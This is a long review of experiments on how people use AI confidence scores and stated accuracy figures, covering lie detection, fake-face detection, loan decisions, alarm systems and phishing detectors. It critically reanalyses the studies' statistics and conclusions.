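The experiment compared models whose confidence scores were generally high with models whose scores were generally low. It did not test the main use of a score, which is to distinguish one model's safer answers from its riskier ones, so it does not show that people ignore confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this use directly and found that people trusted a model more on cases where its confidence was higher.

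Subjects sometimes lost little by ignoring the scores. For three of the four models, the correlation between the score and whether the prediction was right was only 0.18 to 0.28 on these forty dates, and not statistically significant. For the fourth, it was 0.64. Rechkemmer and Yin did not report reliance separately for right and wrong predictions, so their results don't show whether any of the three cues improved people's decisions.

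### Good and bad scores on single cases

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that case-by-case confidence scores clearly affected how much people relied on an AI. The researchers gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

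Fregosi and colleagues called a confidence label well calibrated if it was high when the AI was right or low when it was wrong. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had well-calibrated labels, seven had high confidence for a wrong answer or low confidence for a right one, and five had medium confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones.

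These gains don't show that people can tell good labels from bad ones. Someone who accepts every answer with a high label and rejects every answer with a low one would do well on the eight puzzles and badly on the seven. The detailed results fit this pattern. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they usually accepted its answer if the label was high and usually rejected it if the label was low. On a measure where 1 means people rejected right advice as often as they accepted it, the value was 0.5 for high labels and 6 for low ones. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, more of them accepted its answer if the label was high.

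Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the bad labels, because they rated the AI as slightly less useful on those puzzles (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). The ratings differed much more between high and low labels (2.48 against 1.87). All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with good labels may have differed from the others in difficulty.

The gain of 20 points is also more than a well-calibrated system could be expected to produce. In the usual sense, a system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. Fregosi and colleagues would count the other 20% as miscalibrated, because they are wrong answers with a high score.

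Chat assistants can give the same cue in words. UC Irvine (2025) reports an experiment in which phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly influenced people's confidence in a language model's answers.

### Learning to correct a score

If people take scores at face value, they need some way to find out when the scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried telling people when they were. Participants identified the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time and whose confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. They did ten practice tasks and then thirty more without feedback.

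In a first experiment, 126 people received no feedback, even on the practice tasks. Only 29% of those with an underconfident AI and 26% of those with an overconfident AI recognized that it was miscalibrated. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, participants read at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice task they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters recognized a miscalibrated AI.

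The overconfident AI did not help people significantly more in the second experiment than in the first. Their final answers were 8.0 points more accurate than their initial ones, compared with 7.2 points in the first experiment. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. They trusted the AI's predictions less than people with the well-calibrated AI did, although both groups had practised with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The miscalibrated confidence scores seem to have made people doubt the AI's accuracy, even after they saw the real figure. Li and colleagues gave the warning, the feedback and the total together, so we can't tell what each contributed.

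Longer practice had better results in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026). On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the confidence score.

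The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores related to accuracy differently in each. In the standard group, high scores went with right answers and low scores with wrong ones, and the best cutoff for believing the AI was 50%. The best cutoff was about 75% in the overconfident group, where all the scores were shifted upwards, and about 25% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, low scores went with right answers.

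| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with standard ones. Reversed scores were harder, and 44% of the participants who saw them never got reliably above chance, which Li and Steyvers defined as more than 60% correct over the last twenty trials. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to reach that level.

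Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's score and v is the probability that the person gives to its being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly that person responds to differences between scores. After every trial, both change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome. People began with b at about 0.6, so they took a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance of the AI being right. In the overconfident group, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. By the end, they took a score of 50% to mean a 13% chance and a score of 75% to mean about 76%. w ended up negative for people who learned the reversed scores and stayed near zero for those who didn't.

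The conditions were unusually favourable. Someone who used the scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, and few real scores separate right from wrong answers so well. Participants also got immediate feedback and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Li and colleagues' participants had their own opinions and only ten practice tasks, which may be why they gained so little.

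An accuracy figure could not have replaced this feedback. It would have been 50% in all four groups, and a person who knew only that could do no better than guess. The figure would have been more useful alongside the scores, which averaged about 69% in the overconfident group and 31% in the underconfident one. A person who compared these averages with 50% could have worked out that the scores were too high or too low and, in the model's terms, corrected b. But standard and reversed scores both average 50%, so she could not have learned from the comparison whether w should be positive or negative.

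An accuracy figure can therefore replace agreement as a guide to a system's overall accuracy, and Lu and Yin's subjects largely used it that way. Users can also compare the figure with confidence scores to see whether the scores are generally too high or too low, though Li and colleagues' participants did not make better decisions when they knew this. The figure cannot show whether answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be right. Without case-by-case feedback, users could learn that only if someone else had checked many answers and published how often those with each score were right.

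## Lie detection and fake faces: disclosing accuracy to people who cannot check

An accuracy figure should matter most on tasks that people can barely judge for themselves. Two experiments used tasks on which people without help do only slightly better than chance. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to find the one honest contestant on an old game show. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, asked people to tell computer-generated faces from photographs. Participants in both experiments were not told which answers were right while they were answering.

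### One AI as three advisers

On the game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants claimed to be the same person. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, and the two impostors could lie. Participants read transcripts of five episodes from the 1950s and guessed who was real. Their first guesses were right 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and chose whether to submit it or keep their own. A correct final guess on one randomly drawn transcript earned them $3. The 545 participants, all in the United States, were split into six groups, which differed in whether the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts and whether participants learned that number before choosing. Bhattacharya and colleagues call the three versions of the AI low-, medium- and high-quality advisers.

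All three were the same system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right on 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts. The researchers made it look better or worse by choosing which transcripts to show. The figure was therefore the AI's accuracy on the five transcripts the participant saw, not its accuracy on earlier cases. Outside an experiment, nobody could give users such a figure without checking their own cases.

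| AI's accuracy | Accuracy expected without the figure | Switched, no figure | Switched, with figure | First and final accuracy, no figure | First and final accuracy, with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 21.5% | 13.6% | 30.1%, 25.5% | 25.5%, 25.1% |
| 40% | 56% | 24.3% | 17.1% | 39.8%, 37.5% | 41.8%, 44.0% |
| 60% | 58% | 24.9% | 22.9% | 37.4%, 47.9% | 36.2%, 46.2% |

Participants who saw no figure expected about the same accuracy from all three advisers. They overestimated the low-quality adviser by 34 percentage points and the medium one by 16. Their average expectation across the three groups was 56%, the same as the system's accuracy on the full set, but they could not tell when they had been given transcripts on which the AI did worse. Telling them that the system was 56% accurate would have confirmed what they already thought, and they would still have followed its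 wrong advice.

The switching columns show the share of all transcripts on which participants switched from their own guess to a different one from the AI. The switch fraction is higher because it counts only the transcripts where the two disagreed. If they disagreed on about two thirds of the transcripts, as they would if both guessed randomly among three contestants, the switch fraction for the low-quality adviser fell from roughly a third to a fifth when people saw the accuracy figure.

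A fifth is still too many, because when an AI is right only 20% of the time, someone with no idea who is real should give each of the other two contestants a 40% chance. That person should therefore prefer either of them to the AI's choice.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that relying on the low-quality adviser pushed people's accuracy below their own ability, and that it recovered when they knew the adviser's accuracy rate. Participants who didn't know the rate lost 4.6 percentage points between their first and final guesses, a significant drop, compared with 0.4 points for those who did. But both groups ended at about 25% accuracy. The group that didn't know the rate had started higher, before the experiment treated the two groups differently.

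People who were told the accuracy figure switched about a third less often. If the average loss per switch had stayed the same, the total loss would have shrunk from 4.6 points to about 2.9. It shrank further, either because people who knew the figure chose better moments to switch or because the other group happened to have more right answers to give up. The drop in switching is therefore a firmer result than the size of the benefit.

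### What the figure corrected

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Without an accuracy figure, a person switches if she expects the AI to be right more often than she is. If she is given the figure, she compares her estimate of her own accuracy with the AI's actual accuracy instead. The figure therefore changes her decision only if her estimate of her own accuracy lies between the accuracy she expected of the AI and the figure she is given.

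Suppose a person expects the AI to be right 56% of the time and herself to be right 50% of the time. She will switch to the AI's answer. If she learns that the AI's accuracy is 20%, she will stop switching, but if she learns that it is 60%, she will keep doing so. On this account, disclosure works by correcting expectations, so it reduces reliance on weak advisers and has little effect when an adviser is about as accurate as people assumed.

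The participants' answers give this some support. In the groups that saw no accuracy figure, switching was 4.4 points higher for each additional transcript a person expected the AI to get right. At that rate, correcting the average overestimate for the low-quality adviser, 1.7 transcripts, should reduce switching by 7.4 points. The actual reduction was 7.9. For the medium-quality adviser, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 3.6 points, but the actual reduction was 7.2.

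The evidence that disclosure affects switching differently for good and weak advisers is weak. Disclosure significantly reduced switching to the two weaker advisers and not to the best one, but the difference between those effects, about 7 points in either comparison, was not significant (p = 0.12). Every participant with a given adviser also read the same five transcripts, so quirks of a few episodes could have influenced the results.

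Participants who knew that the high-quality AI adviser was 60% accurate improved their scores from 36% to 46%, no more than those who didn't know. They would have scored 60% if they had submitted the AI's guess every time.

Their confidence in their own first guesses explains why. On average, they gave those guesses a 60% chance of being right, so an AI with 60% accuracy seemed no better than they were. The stated accuracy confirmed what they already correctly expected of the AI, but it didn't correct their far too high estimate of their own accuracy. This fits Yin and colleagues' suggestion that people should learn their own accuracy before they start using a model.

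None of the three advisers was better than people expected, so the experiment did not test whether disclosing accuracy can increase reliance on an AI that people underrate. Expectations also change. If people now expect more from AI than they did from a GPT-4 system, a truthful disclosure of 60% accuracy could disappoint them and discourage them from using an adviser that is far more accurate than they are.

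### Asking for expectations first

Most participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end, when their earlier choices could have influenced their estimates. So the researchers ran six more groups of about 30 people, who gave their estimates before seeing any of the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if they were right. These groups also expected about three correct guesses out of five, whichever adviser they had.

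Guessing the AI's score first seems to have made people switch more often with the low-quality adviser. They switched on 30.7% of transcripts without the accuracy figure and 23.3% with it, compared with 21.5% and 13.6% in the main groups. The figure reduced switching by a similar amount, but it no longer prevented a loss of accuracy. People who guessed and then learned that the AI's score was 20% still lost 6.7 points by following it.

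Bhattacharya and colleagues left the question until the end of the main experiment because they worried that people would act in line with an estimate they had just given. If that is what happened here, a correct figure does not fully displace an expectation someone has already stated. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it would matter for any product that asks users how good they think an AI is before showing them its record.

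### Faces with a true or false label

Of the two studies, only the one by Boyd and colleagues gave people false figures. Each subject classified 18 faces alone and then 18 more with an AI's verdict above each picture. Six faces in each set were photographs, and the other twelve came from six image generators, two from each. Across the whole study, people working alone classified about 56% of the faces correctly.

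In the last part of the study, the AI was right on either 60% or 90% of the faces. The 60% AI was a real detector, and the 90% AI was a set of labels the researchers made up to reach that accuracy. A sentence above each face gave the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%, which was true for half of the groups and false for the others. Each combination of actual and stated accuracy had 50 subjects. The table also includes groups that were not told the AI's accuracy.

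| Real accuracy | Accuracy given | Agreement with the AI | Agreement if people had ignored it | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 55.8% | 51% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 51% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 51% | 60.8% |
| 90% | none | 62.8% | 55% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 55% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 55% | 65.2% |

Describing the weaker AI as 90% accurate raised agreement by 3.9 points, and describing the better one as 60% accurate lowered it by 3.0. Boyd and colleagues report no significance tests for these groups. The groups' averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the two effects together, so the false figures probably had a small influence.

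Real accuracy seems to have mattered more than stated accuracy. Subjects agreed with the better AI on 62.4% of faces when they read that it was the worse one, and with the worse AI on 59.6% when they read that it was the better one. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can recognize how well a model performs, whatever they read about it.

Much of that difference would appear even if everyone ignored the AI. Someone who is right 56% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, will agree with a model that is 60% accurate on about 51% of faces and with one that is 90% accurate on about 55%. The fourth column gives these baselines.

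In the four groups that saw a figure, agreement with the better AI was on average 6.2 points higher than with the weaker one. Up to 3.9 of those points could be coincidental agreement, and with groups of this size the rest could be sampling noise. Measured from the baselines, subjects followed the weaker AI they thought was good (8 points above) about as much as the better AI they thought was weak (7 points above). These baselines are only estimates, since the detector may have tended to make the same mistakes as people, but agreement alone is still poor evidence that subjects sensed which AI was better.

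The same applies to an extra group whose AI was right on only 10% of faces. Their agreement with the AI fell to 47.6%, which Boyd and colleagues take as a sign that people noticed, but they would have agreed with it about 45% of the time even if they had ignored its verdicts. Anyone who realized that the AI was wrong nine times in ten could have reversed its verdicts and scored 90%, but the group averaged 57%.

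Subjects' one real clue to the AI's accuracy was how it labeled obvious fakes. Two of the six generators, ProGAN and StarGANv2, made faces that people recognized as fake 94% and 90% of the time without help, and each set of 18 included four such faces. If the AI's errors fell evenly, the 60% model would have called one or two of the four authentic, while two thirds of the subjects with the 90% model would have seen no such mistake. Users get a little experienced feedback from obvious cases, because they already know the answer. Without such cases, people may have no way to judge an assistant's accuracy. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants found an assistant that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

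Eighteen faces also give participants little time to notice that a description is false, compared with the much longer trials in research on warning systems. The obvious fakes came from generators that researchers published in 2017 and 2020. Better generators may leave fewer of the clues that made those fakes obvious, though people still look for them. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, a 2026 study of fake face images, 72% of the participants who gave feedback after training said they had relied on unnatural skin.

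### How much of the gain people take

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment exactly. The closest later study is *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). It gave 373 people ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, some true and some containing lies. Each account came with a fictitious AI's rating, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants rated the accounts on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other, and both groups knew their AI's accuracy.

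People's ratings stayed about 5 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to the better AI's ratings than to the weaker AI's, but their adjustments still made the better AI's ratings less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a true account gets a higher rating than a lie, where 0.5 is guessing. The better AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its ratings. The weaker one scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, which is not a significant difference. Because every participant was given a true accuracy figure, the study can't separate the effect of the figure from that of the ratings themselves.

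After the task, participants compared their performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (I did better). The group with the 89% accurate AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Participants who rated themselves higher also departed further from the AI's ratings. The researchers excluded 52 people, about one in eight of those who had passed an earlier attention check, because they could not pick out the AI's accuracy from six options afterwards. The results therefore leave out many of the people who did not take in the figure.

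*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) found that lie-detection accuracy fell back to chance when people could overrule a model. Its explanation is truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar reluctance on a different task, in a small study whose test statistics imply 27 participants. The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and its predictions raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%.

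The table compares the three cases in which people had an honest accuracy figure for an AI that was much better than they were. The last column shows their improvement as a share of what they would have gained by always following the AI.

| Study | People alone | AI's accuracy | People with the AI | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, best adviser | 36% | 60% | 46% | 42% |
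| Boyd and colleagues, better AI | 56% | 90% | 65% | 26% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | 37% | about 76% | 50% | about 33% |

Some of the reluctance may come from the tasks. Boyd and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee and had subjects mark the parts of each face that had led them to their answer. A subject who accepted the AI's answer over her own judgment still had to find something to mark.

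Learning about their own mistakes may not quickly correct people's judgment. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged deepfake videos without an AI, learned the right answer for each video, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on another, and they were more confident than their accuracy justified. The study did not test whether seeing their total number of right answers next to an AI's would have made them more willing to defer to it.

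### Which answers to follow

Suppose a participant knows that the AI was right on three of her five transcripts, and suppose she was right on the other two. If she always follows the AI, she scores three. If she could tell which of her own guesses to keep, she would score five, but knowing that the AI was 60% accurate doesn't help her do that.

Participants used their own confidence to decide when to switch, switching about 3 points more often for every 10 points less confident they were in a guess. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, at least from one set of transcripts to another. It averaged about 63% on both the low-quality and medium-quality advisers' sets, though their first guesses were right 28% of the time on the low-quality adviser's set and 41% on the medium-quality adviser's.

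## Whether explaining the figure helps

People may give too little weight to an accuracy figure because a percentage means little to them. They may not know, for example, whether 75% accuracy is good. If so, a better explanation should improve their decisions. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* by comparing the figure with things people might already know.

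### As accurate as the weather forecast

Participants decided whether to approve loan applications, using twelve facts about each, such as the applicant's income and credit history. They gave a first answer, saw the system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Each correct decision earned them ten pence on top of a £1.50 fee. The system was right on seven of the ten applications. In a pilot study, twenty people working without it were right only 43% of the time, so participants could gain a lot by following it.

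The 281 participants formed three groups. One saw only the recommendation, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third read the same figure and that this made the system about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, the five-day weather forecast, or the punctuality of French trains.

| What people saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
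| Recommendation and figure | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, figure and comparison | 102 | 48% |

The agreement fraction, the switch fraction and the trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Accuracy did differ, with the people who read a comparison scoring lower than the others. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%.

The bare figure therefore had no detectable effect. This fits the speed-dating experiments, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% also made no detectable difference. But with about 90 people in each group, a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the effects of stated accuracy in those experiments, would be statistically significant less than half the time.

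Across all groups, participants switched to the system's answer in about 42% of disagreements, and their final answers were right in about 42% of disagreements. If their first answers were as accurate as the pilot group's, the system was right in about three quarters of the disagreements, and switching at random 42% of the time would have produced the right answer in about 46%. Participants thus gained nothing from choosing when to switch, and most of their lost accuracy came from switching too rarely.

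### Whether people understood the figure better

He and colleagues asked participants to rate how understandable and predictable the system was on a five-point scale, but did not test whether they understood the figure. Among those who read a comparison, people who knew its subject well gave average ratings of 3.3 to 3.4, and people who hardly knew it gave 2.9 to 3.0. But overall, those who read a comparison did not rate the system as significantly more understandable than the other groups did. The comparisons may have helped some people and confused others. Alternatively, people who call one thing familiar may also be more inclined to call another understandable.

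Participants found the weather forecast the most useful comparison (3.7 out of 5) and the French trains the least useful (2.4). Of the 102 people who read a comparison, 57 commented on it negatively and 32 positively. Fourteen of the critics thought the percentage was clear enough by itself, another fourteen did not know the subject of the comparison, and eight distrusted the subject. A familiar comparison can also make a figure seem worse than it is, as it did for one participant who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and found it ironic to read that they were 75% accurate.

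The quarter of participants who rated their own number skills lowest made 55% of their decisions correctly, compared with 50% for the quarter who rated theirs highest, and the difference was not significant. If the percentage was the obstacle, people who are bad with numbers should have had the most trouble with it. There is no sign of this in these averages, although they include people who never saw a figure.

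A follow-up study gave 248 new participants all three comparisons, each with four applications. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts (5.1 on a six-point scale) than with French trains (1.7), but reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the comparisons. Because everyone read a comparison with every application, the follow-up can't show whether a comparison works better than a percentage alone.

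These results suggest that misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the low reliance, but they don't rule it out, because the comparisons never clearly improved understanding.

### What a clearer figure leaves unchanged

He and colleagues think that participants overestimated their own skill with loan applications. They did not ask participants to estimate that skill, but participants in the game-show experiment overestimated theirs by a wide margin. The loan participants also started with two example applications, which may have made the task look easier than it was. These were the applications for which a simple statistical model had given its most confident correct answers.

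Overconfidence would explain why a clearer figure changes so little. Suppose a comparison corrects a participant's reading of "75% accurate" from about 60% to 75%. If she thinks she is right 80% of the time, she will still keep her own answers. Changing her mind would require showing her how often she is actually right, as the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments did.

The lower score of the people who read a comparison is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the system could fail and made their own judgment seem safer. But this group scored 7 points lower than the people who saw the bare figure, or 0.7 correct decisions out of ten. If the system was right in three quarters of the disagreements, each switch a person avoided lowered her score by half a correct answer on average. To account for the gap, the group would have had to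 switch about 1.4 fewer times per person, and the average participant switched only about 2.2 times. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed such a large drop. The group may have switched on the wrong applications, or its first answers may have been worse.

### Which accuracy figure to give

The loan study explained one overall figure, but a system that raises alarms has several, and they answer different questions. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared them with 60 participants in a simulated surveillance task. One of their two automated threat detectors produced these results over 50 trials:

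| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13 | 11 |
| Silence | 2 | 24 |

The same four counts give five figures.

| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | (13 + 24) / 50 | 74% | How often is the detector right? |
| Hit rate | 13 / 15 | 87% | If there is a threat, how likely is an alarm? |
| Correct rejection rate | 24 / 35 | 69% | If there is no threat, how likely is silence? |
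| Positive predictive value | 13 / 24 | 54% | If there is an alarm, how likely is a threat? |
| Negative predictive value | 24 / 26 | 92% | If there is silence, how likely is it that there is no threat? |

Someone who has just heard an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value, the probability that the alarm is real. If she mistakes the hit rate for it, she will think this probability is 87% when it is only slightly above 50%.

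The two figures differ more when threats are rare. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner with a 95% hit rate and a 95% correct rejection rate, used where 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, the scanner raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and for 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

Overall reliability can hide this change. If threats appeared in 3% of trials instead of 30%, and the detector in the experiment kept its hit rate and correct rejection rate, its overall reliability would fall only from 74% to 69%, but the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 54% to 8%.

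In the experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while watching for a person in drone photographs. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. Whether or not the detector sounded an alarm, they could trust it and keep steering, or check the photographs and lose steering points. Each participant completed 50 trials with the detector described above and 50 with a better one, which was right 90% of the time. One group knew the detectors' overall reliability, one knew the two predictive values, and one knew the hit rate and correct rejection rate.

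Before starting, all participants calculated their group's figures from an example, with help until they got it right. Any differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to be due to participants not knowing what their figures meant.

| Figure given | Silences left unchecked, 74% detector | Silences left unchecked, 90% detector | Alarms reported unchecked, 74% detector | Alarms reported unchecked, 90% detector | Points per trial, 74% and 90% detector |
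|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 32% | 58% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 18% | 48% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 33% | 55% | 9.9, 11.4 |

People who knew the predictive values trusted the detector's silence most often, and the difference was largest with the weaker detector. They also reported the fewest alarms without checking, but the groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The group who knew the predictive values and the group who knew the overall reliability both scored significantly higher than the group who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

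Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as targets, so that someone whose detector is right in 92% of its silences should leave 92% of them unchecked. But a person who can't tell one silence from another should check either all of them or none, depending on whether a check gains more points than it loses. A correct answer earned at most five points. With the weaker detector, checking a silence could therefore gain at most 5 × 2/26, or about 0.4 points on average, while checking an alarm could gain up to 5 × 11/24, or 2.3 points. Steering earned up to ten points per trial. If each check lost about one of those points, the best strategy would be to check every alarm and no silence. The group with the predictive values came closest to this strategy. The overall figure of 74% could not have led anyone to it, because that figure is the same for alarms and silences.

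All three groups received a figure, so the experiment does not show that any figure was better than none. Participants also learned after every trial whether their own detection answer was right, so they had plenty of experienced feedback as well. The choice of figure still affected what they did over 100 trials. People without feedback would need the right figure more, because they could not learn from experience that many of the alarms were false.

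### The same reliability in positive and negative words

A provider can also describe the same reliability as a chance of success or of failure. People often react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equivalent gain, so the wording could affect how much they rely on a system. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested this with 30 people in a driving simulator. Each person took sixteen short trips in a self-driving car that was right on 100%, 75% or 50% of trips, depending on the group. At an intersection, the car advised either braking or going straight, and the person had seven seconds to choose.

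Before each trip, participants read a description without numbers. The 75% car was described as having either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "a relatively low chance of driving task failure". The wording had no significant effect on trust, on how quickly people responded or on how often they followed the advice. Trust was slightly higher after the negative wording (3.56 against 3.47 out of 5), whereas a fear of loss should have lowered it.

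This is weak evidence about people who can't check a system's answers, because these participants could see for themselves whether a pedestrian was there. They chose correctly on 98% of trips. They followed the three cars on 100%, 76% and 52% of trips, almost exactly as often as the cars were right, so the description had little room to change their choices. Some said in interviews that they had not noticed a difference between the two wordings. A stronger test would use a task like lie detection, where people have to rely on what they are told about the system's accuracy.

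### Explaining where a figure stops applying

A person can understand a percentage and still apply it to the wrong cases. This could easily happen with loan applications like those in the follow-up study, which used only applications on which the researchers' statistical model was close to undecided. The researchers set one recommendation in four to be wrong so that the stated 75% stayed true, but a real system that was 75% accurate across all applications would probably do worse on a set like this. Its users would need to know that the figure was too high for their cases, and they could not learn that from a comparison with the weather forecast.

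Teaching people how such systems work might help. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) examine how lessons about machine learning affect people's use of a model. A narrower approach is to explain where a system becomes less reliable. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people that a model does worse on unusual data helped them rely on it more appropriately.

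With such an explanation, even a user who has checked none of her own cases knows to expect less than the stated figure on unusual ones. But she still has to recognize which cases are unusual. A loan officer may notice that an applicant's income is far outside the normal range, but someone with a legal question may not know whether it is a common one, and a chat assistant's benchmark score doesn't help her find out.

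## Warnings and automated aids: reliability described, then experienced

People who work with alarms and warning systems often read how accurate an aid is before they start, then find out case by case how often it is right. Researchers in this field usually call this accuracy "reliability". Experiments on these aids can therefore show how experienced feedback affects the influence of a stated figure. The speed-dating experiments could not show this because their subjects saw only totals.

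### Two ways to learn a probability

The idea that people respond differently to reliability when it is described than when they experience it comes from research on gambles. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students pairs of options. In one pair, the first option paid four points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, and the second paid three points for certain. Each point was worth two cents.

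Half of the students read these odds. The others saw two buttons without any odds, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that option. They could press as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, 3.2 points against 3. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose it, compared with 88% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

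In the description–experience gap, people who read the odds act as if a rare outcome, here the 20% chance of nothing, were more likely than it is, while people who learn them by sampling outcomes act as if it were less likely.

Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons for the second tendency. The students typically pressed each button only about seven times, and most samples that small contain fewer rare outcomes than the odds would suggest. The students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

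*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar attribute the gap to sampling errors, which arise when people draw small samples. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble above, 24 saw the zero less often than expected from its probability, so they had good reason to like the gamble. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than these sampling errors can explain.

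Someone who uses an accurate AI system is in much the same position as the students with the buttons. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 46% chance of making no mistakes in its first 15 answers. A user who checks those answers may conclude that the system never fails, while someone who has only read the accuracy figure may worry about the 5% of answers that are wrong.

### Phishing warnings

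In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar gap. Their participants judged emails with the help of an automated detector of phishing (fake messages used to obtain passwords and other private information). Chen, Xiong and colleagues point out in an earlier summary of the project that most previous studies had let people discover an aid's reliability by using it, although outside the laboratory someone could often tell them.

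*Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016) reports a study that separated description from experience. For description, participants read the phishing detector's actual reliability; for experience, they got feedback on their choices. The researchers also varied how reliable the detector was and how hard the emails were to judge. They measured trust with a rating, reliance by whether participants followed the detector, and performance by the quality of participants' decisions.

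Feedback improved the calibration of trust in both ratings and behaviour, while the description raised only the ratings. Participants were much better at detection with a more reliable detector, although the size of the benefit may depend on how difficult the emails are.

Stating a detector's accuracy can change how people use it without changing average agreement. Suppose people follow a 60% accurate detector and a 90% accurate detector equally often, on 75% of emails. If being told the true figures led them to follow the weak detector on 65% of emails and the good one on 85%, the descriptions would have helped, but average agreement would still be 75%. A description should therefore be judged by whether it widens the difference between how people treat good and weak detectors. Chen and colleagues report better calibration with feedback but not with description, which suggests that the stated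 figure did not widen that difference.

They conclude that the description–experience gap extends from rare events to common ones. But this comparison is looser than the one with the gambles, where the students with the buttons could learn only the odds from sampling. Feedback on emails also shows people which kinds of email the detector gets wrong and how often they themselves are wrong, so its larger effect may come from this extra information rather than from experiencing a probability instead of reading it. Showing people a run of the detector's successes and failures without the emails would match the gambles more closely.

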